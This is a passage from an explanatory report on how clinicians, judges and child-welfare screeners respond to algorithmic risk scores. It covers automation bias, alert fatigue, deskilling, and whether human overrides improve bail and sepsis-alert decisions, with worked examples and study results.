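People who have seen a model make errors don't reliably spot the next one. In a study by Choudhury and colleagues, 68 participants first saw four correct recommendations and then a wrong one, which 28 of them (41%) accepted. Participants learned after every case whether the recommendation had been correct, and they won or lost points for their decisions, yet they accepted about 51% of the later wrong recommendations. Their trust fell over time in one of the two sets of cases and stayed about level in the other.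 Feedback that a tool is often wrong gives users a reason to be cautious, but it doesn't help them identify which recommendations are wrong.

#### Whether the user can check the answer

People defer more to advice that is harder to verify, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education. An endoscopist can recheck a highlighted patch of tissue within seconds, but a doctor checking a language model's diagnosis may have to repeat most of the reasoning. Sánchez suggests that this difference explains why AI has helped clinicians more with detecting polyps and cancers than with open-ended diagnosis, but no trial has tested this.

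A partial check can help too. Roser and colleagues found that the tool's highlighting had been steady in 82% of the cases in which endoscopists corrected a mistake, but in only 38% of those in which they changed a correct diagnosis to a wrong one. The endoscopists could therefore have treated flickering as a sign that the advice was less reliable.

#### Time pressure

Time pressure could make people more likely to follow a model or to ignore it, depending on which is less work. A hurried doctor may accept a diagnosis that lets her finish the case, while a hurried nurse may dismiss an alert that would add a patient to his list. There is little direct evidence. In Choudhury and colleagues' study, half the participants had 45 seconds for each case and half had no limit. Those with the limit accepted 50.5% of the wrong recommendations, and those without it accepted 49.5%. However, the two groups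 saw different cases, and 45 seconds may have been enough for such short ones.

### Alert fatigue

*Alert fatigue* is a decline in people's response to alerts after they have received many, especially when most were false. Some of this decline is reasonable, because people learn that the model's PPV is low. Suppose a new nurse expects half of all sepsis alerts to be right, and holds that belief as firmly as if she had already seen ten alerts, five of them correct. Her ward uses a model with a PPV of 12%, like version 1 of Epic's model at Michigan. After 25 alerts, three of them correct, her estimate is (5 + 3) / (10 + 25), or 23%. After 100 alerts, 12 of them correct, it is (5 + 12) / (10 + 100), or 15%, which is close to the model's actual PPV.

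She may find the alerts even more discouraging than their PPV would lead one to expect. There is about a 28% chance that her next ten alerts will all be false. She may also learn nothing new from correct alerts, because many are for patients whom doctors are already treating. If she counted only alerts that could have sped up treatment, she would find about one per 38 flagged patients, as at Michigan.

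Learning that most alerts are false becomes harmful when it leads staff to stop looking at them. If a hospital has decided to accept up to nine false alerts for each true one, an alert with a 12% chance of being right is still worth checking. A nurse who dismisses it unread is no longer following the trade-off her hospital chose. She also stops learning from the alerts, because she doesn't find out which of the dismissed ones were correct.

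In a 2006 review, Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of drug-safety warnings in prescribing software. An override isn't necessarily a sign of alert fatigue, since a doctor may have good reason to prescribe two drugs that interact. The warnings also came mostly from fixed rules rather than learned models, so these rates are only a rough guide to how staff treat sepsis scores.

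Alert fatigue can look like algorithm aversion in a log, but the two may need different remedies. A nurse who ignores alerts because nearly all of them are false has judged the tool correctly, and telling her to trust it more would be a mistake.

### Skill loss after routine use

People who use a tool every day may become worse at the task without it. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres that introduced AI for detecting polyps in late 2021. The software was on some days and off others. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after.

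The share of these colonoscopies in which the endoscopists found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% to 22.4% (95% confidence interval for the fall, 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points). A meta-analysis cited in the paper found that using AI raised detection by 8.1 points. The six-point loss would therefore matter most when the software was off or broken.

The study can't establish that AI caused the fall. The patients differed somewhat between the two periods, although the result held after adjustment for age and sex. Workload also changed, and busier endoscopists may have looked less carefully. The analysis includes 795 colonoscopies from before AI was introduced and 1,382 from after, including those done with AI. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), also warned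 against attributing the fall to AI alone. The number of advanced adenomas per colonoscopy did not change.

A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill at finding polyps after endoscopists had used AI. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI, and measured how often the endoscopists found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

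| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Only the inexperienced group's improvement with AI was statistically significant. Once the AI was removed, neither group's detection rate differed clearly from its starting level, after adjustment for differences between patients.

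The two studies are compatible. The Polish endoscopists were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian ones had stopped, so Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may be temporary. The experienced Norwegians also gained nothing from the tool, which may mean that they never came to depend on it. The Norwegian measure excludes polyps smaller than 5 mm, so it would miss a decline limited to those polyps. Three of the inexperienced endoscopists performed only 14 to 25 colonoscopies after the removal, which makes their results imprecise.

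When endoscopists in Roser and colleagues' study judged the videos with AI first and then without it, they became less confident but no less accurate.

### Trust after a move or an update

Users learn about a tool from a particular version at a particular site. A doctor at Emory might learn to worry only about Epic sepsis scores in the high thirties or above. At Michigan, the screen would look the same, but the hospital needs a much lower threshold to catch the same share of cases. If she moved there and kept her habit, she would disregard many patients with sepsis.

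Users can also keep distrusting a model after it has improved. Nurses who learned to dismiss alerts from version 1 of Epic's model without reading them would have no way of noticing that version 2 raises fewer false alarms. Choudhury and colleagues cite experiments in which people who had used a poor system were slow to trust it again, and sometimes trusted it less even as it became more reliable.

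In their own study, each extra point of trust in one recommendation was associated with about 0.27 points more trust in the next. This could mean that trust carries over between cases, or that some people give higher ratings than others. Dratsch and colleagues' design comes closer to an unannounced update, because the suggestions were correct for the first ten mammograms and wrong for 30% of the rest. But every participant saw the ten correct suggestions first, so the experiment can't show how much those suggestions contributed to the later mistakes. Neither study followed users through a real move to a new setting or a real software update.

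An update can also cause harm by changing which cases the model gets wrong. Suppose the old version misjudges 10 of every 100 patients, and all ten are having chemotherapy. The nurses know this, so they check the chemotherapy patients themselves and catch all ten errors. The new version misjudges six patients in 100, none of whom is having chemotherapy. If the nurses keep checking the chemotherapy patients and following the model for everyone else, all six errors will affect care, even though the new version is more accurate.

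## Whether human overrides improve decisions

Nurses who know the model misjudges chemotherapy patients have a good reason to override it and check those patients themselves. To find out whether overrides help overall, a hospital would have to compare its patients' actual outcomes with the outcomes they would have had if staff had always followed the model. It can observe only the actual outcomes. The most informative attempts to estimate what would have happened without overrides come from bail and child welfare.

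### Outcomes that a decision hides

Courts observe misconduct (a missed court date or an arrest for a new crime) only among defendants whom judges released, a problem known as selective labels. Judges released these defendants partly because they seemed safe, so they are not typical of all defendants.

Suppose a tool recommends releasing 400 of 500 defendants and detaining the other 100. If the court released everyone, 40 of the 400 (10%) and 40 of the 100 (40%) would commit misconduct. Three judges each hear 500 such cases. All three release the 400 and also release 50 of the 100 against the tool's advice, but each judge chooses those 50 in a different way.

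| Judge | Misconduct among the 50 overrides | Misconduct among all 450 released |
|---|---|---|
| A, who picks mostly safe people | 10 (20%) | 50 (11.1%) |
| B, who picks at random | 20 (40%) | 60 (13.3%) |
| C, who picks more risky people than safe ones | 30 (60%) | 70 (15.6%) |

Raw outcomes suggest that all three judges should stop overriding. Even Judge A's overrides go wrong twice as often as the recommendations she followed, although she chose well from a risky group. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) reports the same kind of gap in real bail decisions from a large mid-Atlantic city. Defendants whom judges released against the tool's advice had a misconduct rate 14.8 percentage points higher than those released in line with it. That gap alone doesn't show whether the overrides were good or bad.

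When a judge detains a defendant whom the tool advised releasing, no one can tell from the records whether the detention was a mistake, because a detained defendant can't miss court or commit a new crime outside.

A fairer test compares the judges with the tool when it also releases 450 people. If the tool's scores can't distinguish among the 100 high-risk defendants, 20 of the 50 extra people it releases would commit misconduct, for a total of 60 out of 450, or 13.3%. Judge A's misconduct rate is 2.2 percentage points lower than the tool's, Judge B's is the same, and Judge C's is 2.2 points higher.

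An analyst could not see this from Judge A's own records. Of the high-risk people she released, 20% committed misconduct. An analyst who assumed the same rate for those she detained would expect only 10 cases of misconduct among the extra 50 people the tool would release, and would conclude that she was no better than the tool.

### Comparing each judge with the tool at the same release rate

Angelova and colleagues studied 37,855 cases heard by 62 judges between October 2016 and March 2020. For each case, the judge saw two risk scores from 1 to 6, one for missing court and one for a new arrest, and a recommendation to release or detain. The judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of those to detain, or 18% overall.

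For each judge, the researchers calculated:

effect of discretion = judge's misconduct rate − tool's misconduct rate at the same release rate

Both rates are shares of the people released. Judges released anywhere from just over 70% to more than 95% of defendants, and how many to release is partly a question of values. Holding the release rate fixed removes that disagreement, so the comparison shows only who is better at choosing whom to release. It also avoids having to decide how many unnecessary detentions are as bad as one case of misconduct, because if two methods detain the same number of people, the one that releases fewer people who commit misconduct also detains fewer people who wouldn't have.

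The judge's rate comes straight from the records. The tool's rate has to include people whom it would have released but the judge detained. To estimate it, the researchers relied on the court's rota. Judges covered shifts around the clock, so which judge a defendant got was close to random among people arrested at the same time and place. The judges' defendants were therefore alike on average. The estimate works as follows:

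1. The analyst takes all defendants whose risk score is at or below some cut-off.
2. For each judge, she plots the share of these defendants the judge released against the misconduct rate among those released.
3. She fits a straight line through the 62 points and extends it to a release rate of 100%. At that point no outcomes are hidden, so the line gives the average risk of the whole group.
4. She repeats this for other cut-offs, which gives the tool's misconduct rate at each release rate.

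Many judges released nearly all the low-scoring defendants, so the line didn't have to extend far beyond the data. It gave an estimated misconduct rate of 13.8% for everyone the tool recommended releasing and 14.7% for all defendants.

On average, the misconduct rate among defendants the judges released was 2.4 percentage points higher, or about 15% higher, than it would have been under the tool at the same release rate. An estimated 90% of judges did worse than the tool and 10% did better. The 90% estimate has a standard error of 6 points, so the true share could plausibly be below 80%. Angelova and colleagues also estimate that 69% of judges did worse than they would have by releasing people at random, but this estimate is much less certain, with a plausible range from about 40% to 97%.

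The judges released 83% of defendants, and the misconduct rate among those released was 15.9%, so there were about 13 cases of misconduct per 100 defendants overall. The paper also points out that the city could have had a lower misconduct rate by releasing everyone, but that would have raised the number of cases to about 15 per 100 defendants.

Some judges who did worse might have had other aims, such as keeping a family together, which would make them look inaccurate by this measure. But the law in this city required judges to consider only the risk of misconduct, so the measure is fairer here than it would be at sentencing. The results changed little when the researchers counted only missed court dates, only new crimes or only violent ones. When they weighted each type of misconduct by its cost to society, 91% of judges did worse than the tool.

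The differences between judges were not just luck. The researchers split each judge's cases into an earlier and a later half. When a judge's earlier cases predicted a misconduct rate one point worse than the tool's, the rate in the later cases was about 0.7 points worse than the tool's on average.

### What the better judges did differently

The researchers divided the judges into a group likely to do worse than the tool and a smaller group with a better chance of beating it. The smaller group's misconduct rate was 1.5 points below the tool's, and the larger group's was 3.5 points above it. Both groups overrode the tool about equally often, at the same scores and for defendants with similar records, so a court could not have identified its better judges by counting overrides.

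To find the source of the difference, Angelova and colleagues trained a model to imitate each group's decisions, using only information that the tool also had. The two models performed almost identically, and slightly worse than the tool. The better judges outperformed the model of their own decisions, while the other judges did worse than theirs. The difference therefore probably came from how the judges used information that the tool lacked.

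The weaker judges were less likely than the better judges to release people with no telephone number or an out-of-state address, though neither was a strong predictor of risk. They were more likely to release people accused of violence against an adult, or people about whom a pretrial officer had noted an aggravating factor, though both predicted misconduct. In a survey, the weaker judges gave far more importance to demographic factors such as race, while the better judges gave more importance to mental health, drug use and money.

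The two groups also reacted differently after hearing the case of someone arrested for a serious violent crime while on pretrial release. Over the next four shifts, the weaker judges' release rate for unrelated defendants fell by 5.6 percentage points, while the better judges' rate hardly changed. The difference between the groups is only borderline significant, because each estimate has a standard error of 2.2 points.

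The weaker judges were also about 10 percentage points more likely to set money bail for defendants with the same risk score. The better judges more often ordered supervision, drug and alcohol conditions, or no contact with the victim. If treatment for addiction keeps some people from reoffending, part of the better judges' advantage came from changing what defendants did rather than from predicting it better. That would still be a good reason to let them depart from a tool that only recommends release or detention.

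Experience, sex, political party and a law degree did not predict which judges were better. Former police officers were 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group, but the sample had only 62 judges, so this finding is a weak basis for choosing whom to trust with overrides.

### A randomised trial in Dane County

All the judges in the mid-Atlantic city saw the tool's advice, so the study can't show how they would have decided without it. A trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, made that comparison possible. From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, court staff calculated the Public Safety Assessment for every eligible case. They gave the printout to the commissioner, the court official who decided on bail, only if the case number was even. The commissioner chose between a signature bond, which requires no payment up front, and cash bail.

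In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025) analysed 1,891 cases from the trial's interim data. They counted cash bail as a false positive if the person would not have committed a new crime on a signature bond, and a signature bond as a false negative if the person then committed one.

Selective labels hide the first kind of error, because nobody sees how a person given cash bail would have behaved without it. The trial's design can still show whether the number of these errors changed. The counts in an earlier analysis, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020), illustrate this.

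| | Score hidden (943 cases) | Score shown (948 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, then a new crime | 211 (22.4%) | 202 (21.3%) |
| Signature bond, no new crime | 494 (52.4%) | 503 (53.1%) |
| Cash bail | 238 (25.2%) | 243 (25.6%) |

When the commissioner saw the score, false negatives (the first row) fell by 1.1 points. False positives are the defendants in the third row who received cash bail but would have stayed out of trouble on a signature bond. The table doesn't count them separately, but the change in their share can be inferred. Case numbers split the defendants at random, so the share who would have stayed out of trouble on a signature bond should be the same in both columns. The share who received a signature bond and did stay out of trouble (the second row) was 0.7 points higher when the score was visible, so the share of false positives must have been 0.7 points lower.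 Together, the two changes amount to about 1.7 points fewer errors, with a margin of error of around seven points either way.

Ben-Michael and colleagues analyzed a slightly updated version of these data, adjusting for differences between cases, and found no significant change in either kind of error. The commissioner agreed with the tool about 6 percentage points more often when he saw its advice, but his decisions were not measurably more accurate. The first-year sample is too small to rule out a small benefit.

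The full trial found no benefit either. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports that decisions moved modestly towards the tool's advice. Among people with a new-crime score of 5 out of 6, for example, 45% received a signature bond when the score was visible and 58% when it was hidden. But new criminal activity occurred in 28% of cases with the score and 27% without it, and missed court dates, days in jail and measures of racial fairness did not differ significantly.

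Danser and colleagues suggest two reasons. The scores separated high-risk from low-risk people poorly in Dane County, and bail seemed to change the behaviour of only about 5% of defendants. If bail does affect so few people, even perfect bail decisions would have prevented few new crimes. The scores' poor performance may be another case of a model transferring badly, since the Public Safety Assessment uses the same scoring everywhere, as version 1 of Epic's sepsis model did. However, the evidence for that poor performance covers only people who spent at least a day out of jail, so selective labels may make the scores look weaker than they are.

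Decisions can also move towards a tool's advice without becoming better informed. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* used a natural experiment in which bail judges received explicit recommendations in some cases but not others. Lenient recommendations raised the number of lenient decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases. Albright's explanation is that a recommendation changes the consequences of a decision for the judge. For example, a judge who releases someone may expect less blame if the tool advised it.

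#### How many judges the trial covered

*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF System* (Greiner, Halen and colleagues, 2020) reports that a single commissioner conducted the overwhelming majority of the trial's hearings. The confidence intervals cover uncertainty about cases, but not about how another commissioner would have responded to the same printout.

This commissioner called the tool the best he had and believed it improved his decisions. He told the researchers he would be astonished if it had no effect on outcomes. He also thought he had become better at guessing the score when he couldn't see it. If so, the tool may have influenced some decisions in the group without it, which would make its measured effect too small. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) uses the Dane County data to simulate the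 general problem, in which an experiment's design changes how people respond to a score and therefore how useful the score appears.

### Estimating the results of a policy nobody tried

The tool alone did not set bail for any group in the trial. But staff calculated its recommendation in every case, so Ben-Michael and colleagues could see where always following it would have changed the decision. Where the tool and the commissioner agreed, they made the same errors, so any difference in their error rates comes from the cases where they disagreed.

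In an invented set of 100 cases, the tool and the commissioner disagreed on 30. In 22 of these, the tool recommended cash bail and the commissioner gave a signature bond. Of those 22 people, 14 committed no new crime and 8 did. In the other 8 disagreements, the tool recommended a signature bond and the commissioner set cash bail. Nobody knows how many of these 8 people would have committed a new crime on a signature bond, but the number must be between 0 and 8.

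| Change from always following the tool | If none of the 8 would have committed a new crime | If all 8 would have |
|---|---|---|
| Unnecessary cash bail | 14 − 8 = 6 more | 14 more |
| Signature bonds followed by a new crime | 8 fewer | 8 − 8 = no change |
| All errors | 2 fewer | 14 more |

Following the tool would lead to between 6 and 14 more cases of unnecessary cash bail, whatever the hidden outcomes were, but the total number of errors could rise or fall. If the county considers unnecessary cash bail at least one and a half times as bad as a missed new crime, the tool is worse at both extremes. Even at the extreme that favors the tool, 6 more cases of unnecessary bail would outweigh 8 fewer missed crimes, because 6 × 1.5 is 9.

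Random assignment can narrow the limits. If the commissioner gave a certain kind of defendant signature bonds more often in one half of the trial, those defendants' outcomes also provide information about similar defendants in the other half, where he set cash bail more often.

In the real data, the commissioner and the tool disagreed in slightly more than 30% of cases when he couldn't see its advice, and the tool was usually harsher. Always following the tool would have led to substantially more unnecessary cash bail, while the difference in missed new crimes (false negatives) was generally not significant. The commissioner's decisions were clearly better than the tool's only if one unnecessary cash bail is considered at least 1.78 times as bad as one missed new crime. At lower ratios the results were inconclusive, and the tool wasn't clearly better at any ratio the researchers tested.

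With both errors weighted equally, the tool alone was significantly worse for non-white defendants but not for defendants as a whole. The paper's summary, that the tool alone classified people less accurately, is therefore too simple. Someone who thinks a new crime is worse than an unnecessary demand for bail money can't conclude from these data that the commissioner should keep overriding the tool.

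Ben-Michael and colleagues applied the same method to Llama 3, an openly available language model that is now well out of date. Llama 3 received the same inputs as the tool and was also harsher than the commissioner.

### Why the two bail studies can both be right

Most judges in the mid-Atlantic city did worse than their tool, while the Dane County commissioner did at least as well as his tool on most measures. The two studies differ in almost everything that could affect whether overrides improve decisions.

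| | Mid-Atlantic city | Dane County |
|---|---|---|
| Decision-makers | 62 judges | Mostly one commissioner |
| Tool | Developed and updated locally | Same scoring in every jurisdiction |
| Other information | Mainly a written report | A police affidavit and statements from both sides' lawyers |
| How the tool's policy is defined | Its ranking, at each judge's own release rate | Its actual recommendations |
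| Measure of error | Misconduct among people released | Unnecessary cash bail and new crimes, weighted by cost |

The tool's threshold for recommending harsher treatment may matter most. In Dane County, the tool recommended cash bail more often than the commissioner set it, so following its advice would have meant treating more people harshly. This lower threshold would have produced some of the extra false positives even if the tool ranked people well. Angelova and colleagues removed that effect by matching the tool's release rate to each judge's. The gap would probably have been smaller if Dane County had adjusted its tool to recommend cash bail only as often as the commissioner set it.

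The commissioner also had more information to add to the tool's advice. He had read a sworn account of the incident, and lawyers from both sides attended the hearing and could tell him about a defendant's job, family or history. In the mid-Atlantic city, judges generally decided before the hearing, from a report that contained the tool's advice, and the prosecutor almost never attended. If good overrides depend on information the tool lacks, judges who get little of that information should make fewer good overrides.

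The commissioner may also have been unusually good. One judge in ten beat the tool in the mid-Atlantic city, and a trial covering only that judge would have made overrides look much better.

### Wrong scores in Allegheny County

The bail studies measure overrides of a tool that was working as intended, but a fault in Allegheny County's child-welfare tool offered a rare chance to study how people respond to a malfunctioning tool. After the county introduced the tool in August 2016, some of its live database queries wrongly returned zeros. The tool could therefore have counted no earlier reports of neglect for a family that had several. Call screeners saw the resulting score, from 1 to 20, without knowing about the fault.

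De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, later recalculated the scores and compared them with the scores screeners had seen. The two were usually equal or close, but where they differed, the screeners' decisions followed the recalculated score more closely than the displayed one. The results are clearest for calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15.

| Displayed score of 11 to 15 | Calls investigated | Investigated calls that led to services for the family |
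|---|---|---|
| Too low | Almost 60% | More than half |
| Correct or too high | About 30% | 15% |

If the screeners had relied only on the score they saw, they would have investigated both groups at about the same rate. They were much less successful with scores that were too high. Below the top of the scale, they investigated overestimated calls about as often as correctly scored ones. At the top, the tool marked calls for mandatory investigation, which screeners could skip only with a supervisor's approval. They investigated 66% of all calls marked this way and 57% of those marked by mistake.

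The screeners took some account of the tool. Before its introduction, they investigated 58% of the calls that would have met the standard for a mandatory investigation, and afterwards they investigated 71%. The overall share of calls investigated stayed at about 45%, so the increase came from a change in which calls they chose.

#### Why access to the original records may have mattered

The fault affected the calculation but not the county's records. A screener had heard the call and could still see the family's correct history when she looked it up. Screeners had learned to work from these records before the tool existed, so they could catch the error without understanding the model or suspecting a fault. The doctors in Bern had no comparable way to notice that BEACON's risk estimates were falling as laboratory results grew older.

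De-Arteaga and colleagues could not test this explanation, because every screener had the same access to the records. The explanation suggests that the result won't extend to all kinds of model error. A screener who can see six earlier reports can easily correct a score that counted them as zero. But if the data are right and the model gives them the wrong weight, the records contain no error for the screener to notice. New staff who have never worked without a score may also be less inclined to check the records.

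#### Why the recalculated score is an imperfect standard

The recalculated score is the same model's estimate, from corrected inputs, of whether the county will remove the child or receive another call, which is different from the true risk to the child. Screeners who agreed with the score may have been agreeing with the model's mistakes.

Some of the differences were also unrelated to the fault. Records change as a case develops, and the person listed as the suspected abuser may change after the call. If an investigation uncovered new facts about a family, the later score could be higher because the screener had sent someone to investigate. That would make her seem better than she was at spotting scores that were too low. De-Arteaga and colleagues think these changes affected scores much less than the false zeros did.

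The figures for services provide a partial check, since a caseworker decides on services after visiting the family. Families whose scores had been too low were over three times as likely to receive them. But these labels are selective too, because nobody visited the families whom screeners chose not to investigate. The data therefore can't show how many children in danger the screeners missed. The study also doesn't estimate how many children a policy of always following the corrected score would have found.

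### Hiring, medicine and pooled experiments

Hiring data, like bail data, are missing some outcomes, because a company never learns how well a rejected applicant would have worked. In a 2018 study that Angelova and colleagues cite, Mitchell Hoffman, Lisa Kahn and Danielle Li found that managers who overrode job test results more often made worse hires. In the bail data, judges who overrode more often did no worse than the others. A high override rate may therefore be a sign of poor decisions in some organisations but not in others.

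In a 2023 experiment by Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues, giving radiologists an algorithm's predictions did not make their decisions more accurate on average. The predictions helped only when the radiologists also received information about the patient's background. This fits the bail results, in which the people who improved on a tool seemed to do so by using information it lacked.

The broadest evidence comes from a 2024 meta-analysis by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, which pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. On average, people working with an AI system did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the person or the AI alone. The losses were concentrated in tasks that involved making a decision. The combination tended to beat both when people were more accurate than the AI, but adding a person tended to lower accuracy when the AI was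 more accurate. Today's systems are much more capable than those in the experiments, so AI probably outperforms people more often now.

The endoscopists in Roser and colleagues' study fit the second pattern, since they were less accurate with the tool (74%) than the tool was alone (85%). The study's counts imply that they were 69% accurate without it. The gain from 69% to 74% is the relevant figure for a hospital deciding whether to introduce such a tool, while the gap between 74% and 85% matters more to a hospital that already has the tool and is deciding how freely its doctors should depart from the advice.

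## Designs for alerts, overrides and handing cases to people

The software's design partly determines how freely users depart from its advice. An alert that users can dismiss with one click is easier to override than one that requires a form sent to a supervisor. The designs below start with one in which the user acts first and end with one in which the software decides whether anyone sees the case.

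| Design | Error it prevents | Error it invites |
|---|---|---|
| Score on request: the user opens the score when she wants it | Following the model before thinking about the case | Nobody opens the score of a patient in danger |
| Interruptive alert: a message appears when the score reaches the threshold | Missing a patient nobody was worried about | Staff dismiss alerts unread |
| Default recommendation: the proposed action goes ahead unless someone changes it | Forgetting a step that most patients need | A wrong action goes ahead because nobody did anything |
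| Override with a stated reason | Careless departures from good advice | Users follow bad advice to avoid the form |
| Override with a supervisor's approval | One person's poor judgement | Users don't ask, or the answer comes too late |
| Automatic deferral: the software answers some cases and hands over the rest | Spending experts' time on easy cases | Mistakes on cases that no person sees |

A risk score that clinicians must request helps only when they request it. Similarly, the Houston sepsis alert appeared only when a clinician opened the chart. An interruptive alert reaches clinicians without either step, but it takes their attention away from another patient, usually for a false alarm. Hospitals mute repeat alerts to limit these interruptions, although at Tufts muting for eight hours lowered the measured AUROC to near chance.

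When a model's recommendation is set as the default, people follow it unless they act to change it. If an order form comes with antibiotics already ticked, for example, a tired doctor who simply signs it orders the antibiotics the model chose. A wrong default is therefore likely to do more harm than a wrong suggestion.

Asking users for a reason when they override the model makes overriding slower, whether or not the override is justified. Because users don't have to give a reason for following the model, this also gives them an incentive to agree with it. A site could remove that incentive by instead asking for a reason after a random sample of all decisions.

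Supervisors can catch mistakes, but a supervisor who sees only the score and a short request knows less about the case than the person who made the request. Under Allegheny County's approval rule, screeners still investigated 57% of the calls that the tool had marked by mistake.

### Alerts sent directly to rapid response teams

RWJBarnabas Health, a hospital system in New Jersey, connected the Epic Deterioration Index to its rapid response teams, the critical-care staff who go to the bedside of ward patients whose condition is getting worse. The index had done about as well in outside studies as in Epic's own tests. The journal NEJM AI published the results from RWJBarnabas's 11 hospitals in 2026.

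The Epic Deterioration Index (EDI) uses 31 items from the record and updates every 15 minutes. *RWJBarnabas Links Real-Time Epic EDI Alerts Directly to Rapid Response Teams* (Pennic, 2026) describes three bands: green below 30, yellow from 30 to 59, and red above 60. When a patient enters the red band, the software messages the phones of the team on duty. It sends nothing if the patient is already receiving intensive or comfort care, or has had a rapid response or sepsis alert in the past six hours. These exclusions remove many alerts that could not change a patient's care.

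The study covered 23,132 high-risk patients. According to Rutgers Health's *RWJBarnabas Health and Rutgers Researchers Find AI Tool Helps Detect Patients*, the share who died in hospital fell from 23.1% before the system was introduced to 18.6% afterwards. Rapid response teams attended 37.5% of high-risk stays, up from 25.3%, and transfers to intensive care did not rise significantly. After adjustment for differences in patients' risk, the odds of death were 18% lower.

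#### What the before-and-after comparison can show

A before-and-after comparison can't prove that the alerts caused the reduction, although Pennic writes that the study "proved" this. Anything else that changed over the same period could also have affected the result. RWJBarnabas piloted the system at one hospital and then quickly introduced it at the other ten, which left little time to compare hospitals with and without it.

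The odds of death fell by 24% in the unadjusted data and by 18% after adjustment, so some of the fall probably came from the later patients being at somewhat lower risk to begin with. Adjustment can correct only for differences that the hospitals recorded.

The system could have changed which patients counted as high-risk. If nurses took vital signs more often after the launch, the index would have had more chances to cross 60, and patients with only a brief abnormal reading would have joined the high-risk group. Suppose 1,000 patients have a death rate of 23.1%, and 330 milder cases with a death rate of 5% join them. The combined death rate is 18.6%, even though no patient's chance of survival has changed.

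The size of the effect is another reason for caution. An 18% reduction in the odds of death would lower a death rate of 23.1% to about 19.8%, or 3.3 fewer deaths per 100 patients. The teams attended about 12 more stays per 100, so if the whole benefit came from those extra visits, more than one in four of them would have had to prevent a death. Some of the benefit could have come from earlier visits to patients the teams would have seen anyway, or from the rest of the programme. The researchers credit a combination of staff education, greater awareness, alerts in the record and messages to the teams.

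#### Patients just below the threshold

Patients whose scores peaked just below 60 can help separate the effect of the messages from that of other changes. They were in the same hospitals in the same years, but their scores were too low to trigger a call to a team. If deaths fell as much among them as among patients whose scores peaked just above 60, the messages probably did not cause the decline.

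This comparison has weaknesses too. Staff who had learned to watch the index would also have watched patients in the yellow band, so the comparison would miss any benefit from training. Patients below the threshold are less ill, so an unrelated improvement in the care of the sickest patients might not affect them. A patient treated promptly at a score of 55 may never reach 60, which would put one of the system's successes in the comparison group.

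Gallo, Shieh and colleagues (2024), in *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration*, used the threshold more directly in a study of 9,938 patients at one academic hospital with the same Epic index. Patients who score just above and just below a threshold should be nearly alike, but only those above it trigger the response, so a sudden change in outcomes at that point is probably due to the response. Patients just above the threshold were 10.4 percentage points less likely than those just below it to need a rapid response team, be transferred to intensive care or have a cardiac arrest. This method gives better evidence of cause than a before-and-after comparison, but the result applies only to patients near the threshold.

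The RWJBarnabas study also took more rapid response calls as a sign that the system was working, while Gallo and colleagues counted a call as a bad outcome. Both views can make sense, since a call may mean that staff noticed a problem early or that they failed to prevent one. A hospital that tracks calls should decide in advance which of these it expects a call to mean.

#### Whether the index itself matters

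The Epic index may not be the best score for this purpose. *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence* compared six scores on 362,926 patient encounters, and the index did worse than NEWS, a simple score that a nurse can work out without a computer. At the high-risk threshold, the index gave a median warning of one hour and NEWS gave eight. If the RWJBarnabas programme did save lives, much of the benefit may have come from how staff responded to the alerts, and a hospital could get a similar benefit by sending NEWS alerts to the same phones.

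Randomised trials of other systems make a real benefit more plausible. One trial, described in NEJM Journal Watch, tested a warning score based on nurses' real-time notes in 74 hospital units with about 60,000 admissions. In-hospital deaths were 0.55% in units with the score and 0.95% in the others, or one fewer death for every 250 patients. *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* (2024) reports a trial in which 39 physicians cared for 15,965 patients. Deaths within 90 days were significantly lower when the physicians received warnings about patients with high-risk heart tracings.

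Studies without random assignment have reported similar benefits. *Implementation of an AI-Based Clinical Decision Support System Predicting In-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* covers 164,761 admissions to three South Korean hospitals that introduced an alert. Cardiac arrests on the wards fell by 21% and in-hospital deaths by 15%. The hospitals introduced the alert at different times, so a change that affected all three at once is less likely to explain the result.

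A trial of optional alerts is much weaker evidence. In *Clinical Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction Model for Cardiac Arrest*, 2,906 patients triggered an alert, and staff reassessed or treated 1,409 of them (48.4%) within 24 hours. Cardiac arrests on the ward occurred in 1.06% of the patients who got this response and 2.07% of those who did not. But the researchers formed the groups according to what staff did after the alert. If a patient had an arrest ten minutes after the alert, staff might not have had time to reassess them, which would put them in the group without a response. Patients moved to intensive care could no longer have an arrest on the ward.

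### Asking for the user's judgement first

A tool can hide its advice until the user has recorded her own answer. This prevents her from adopting the advice without first forming her own judgment, and it records what she would have decided alone, which most override logs omit.

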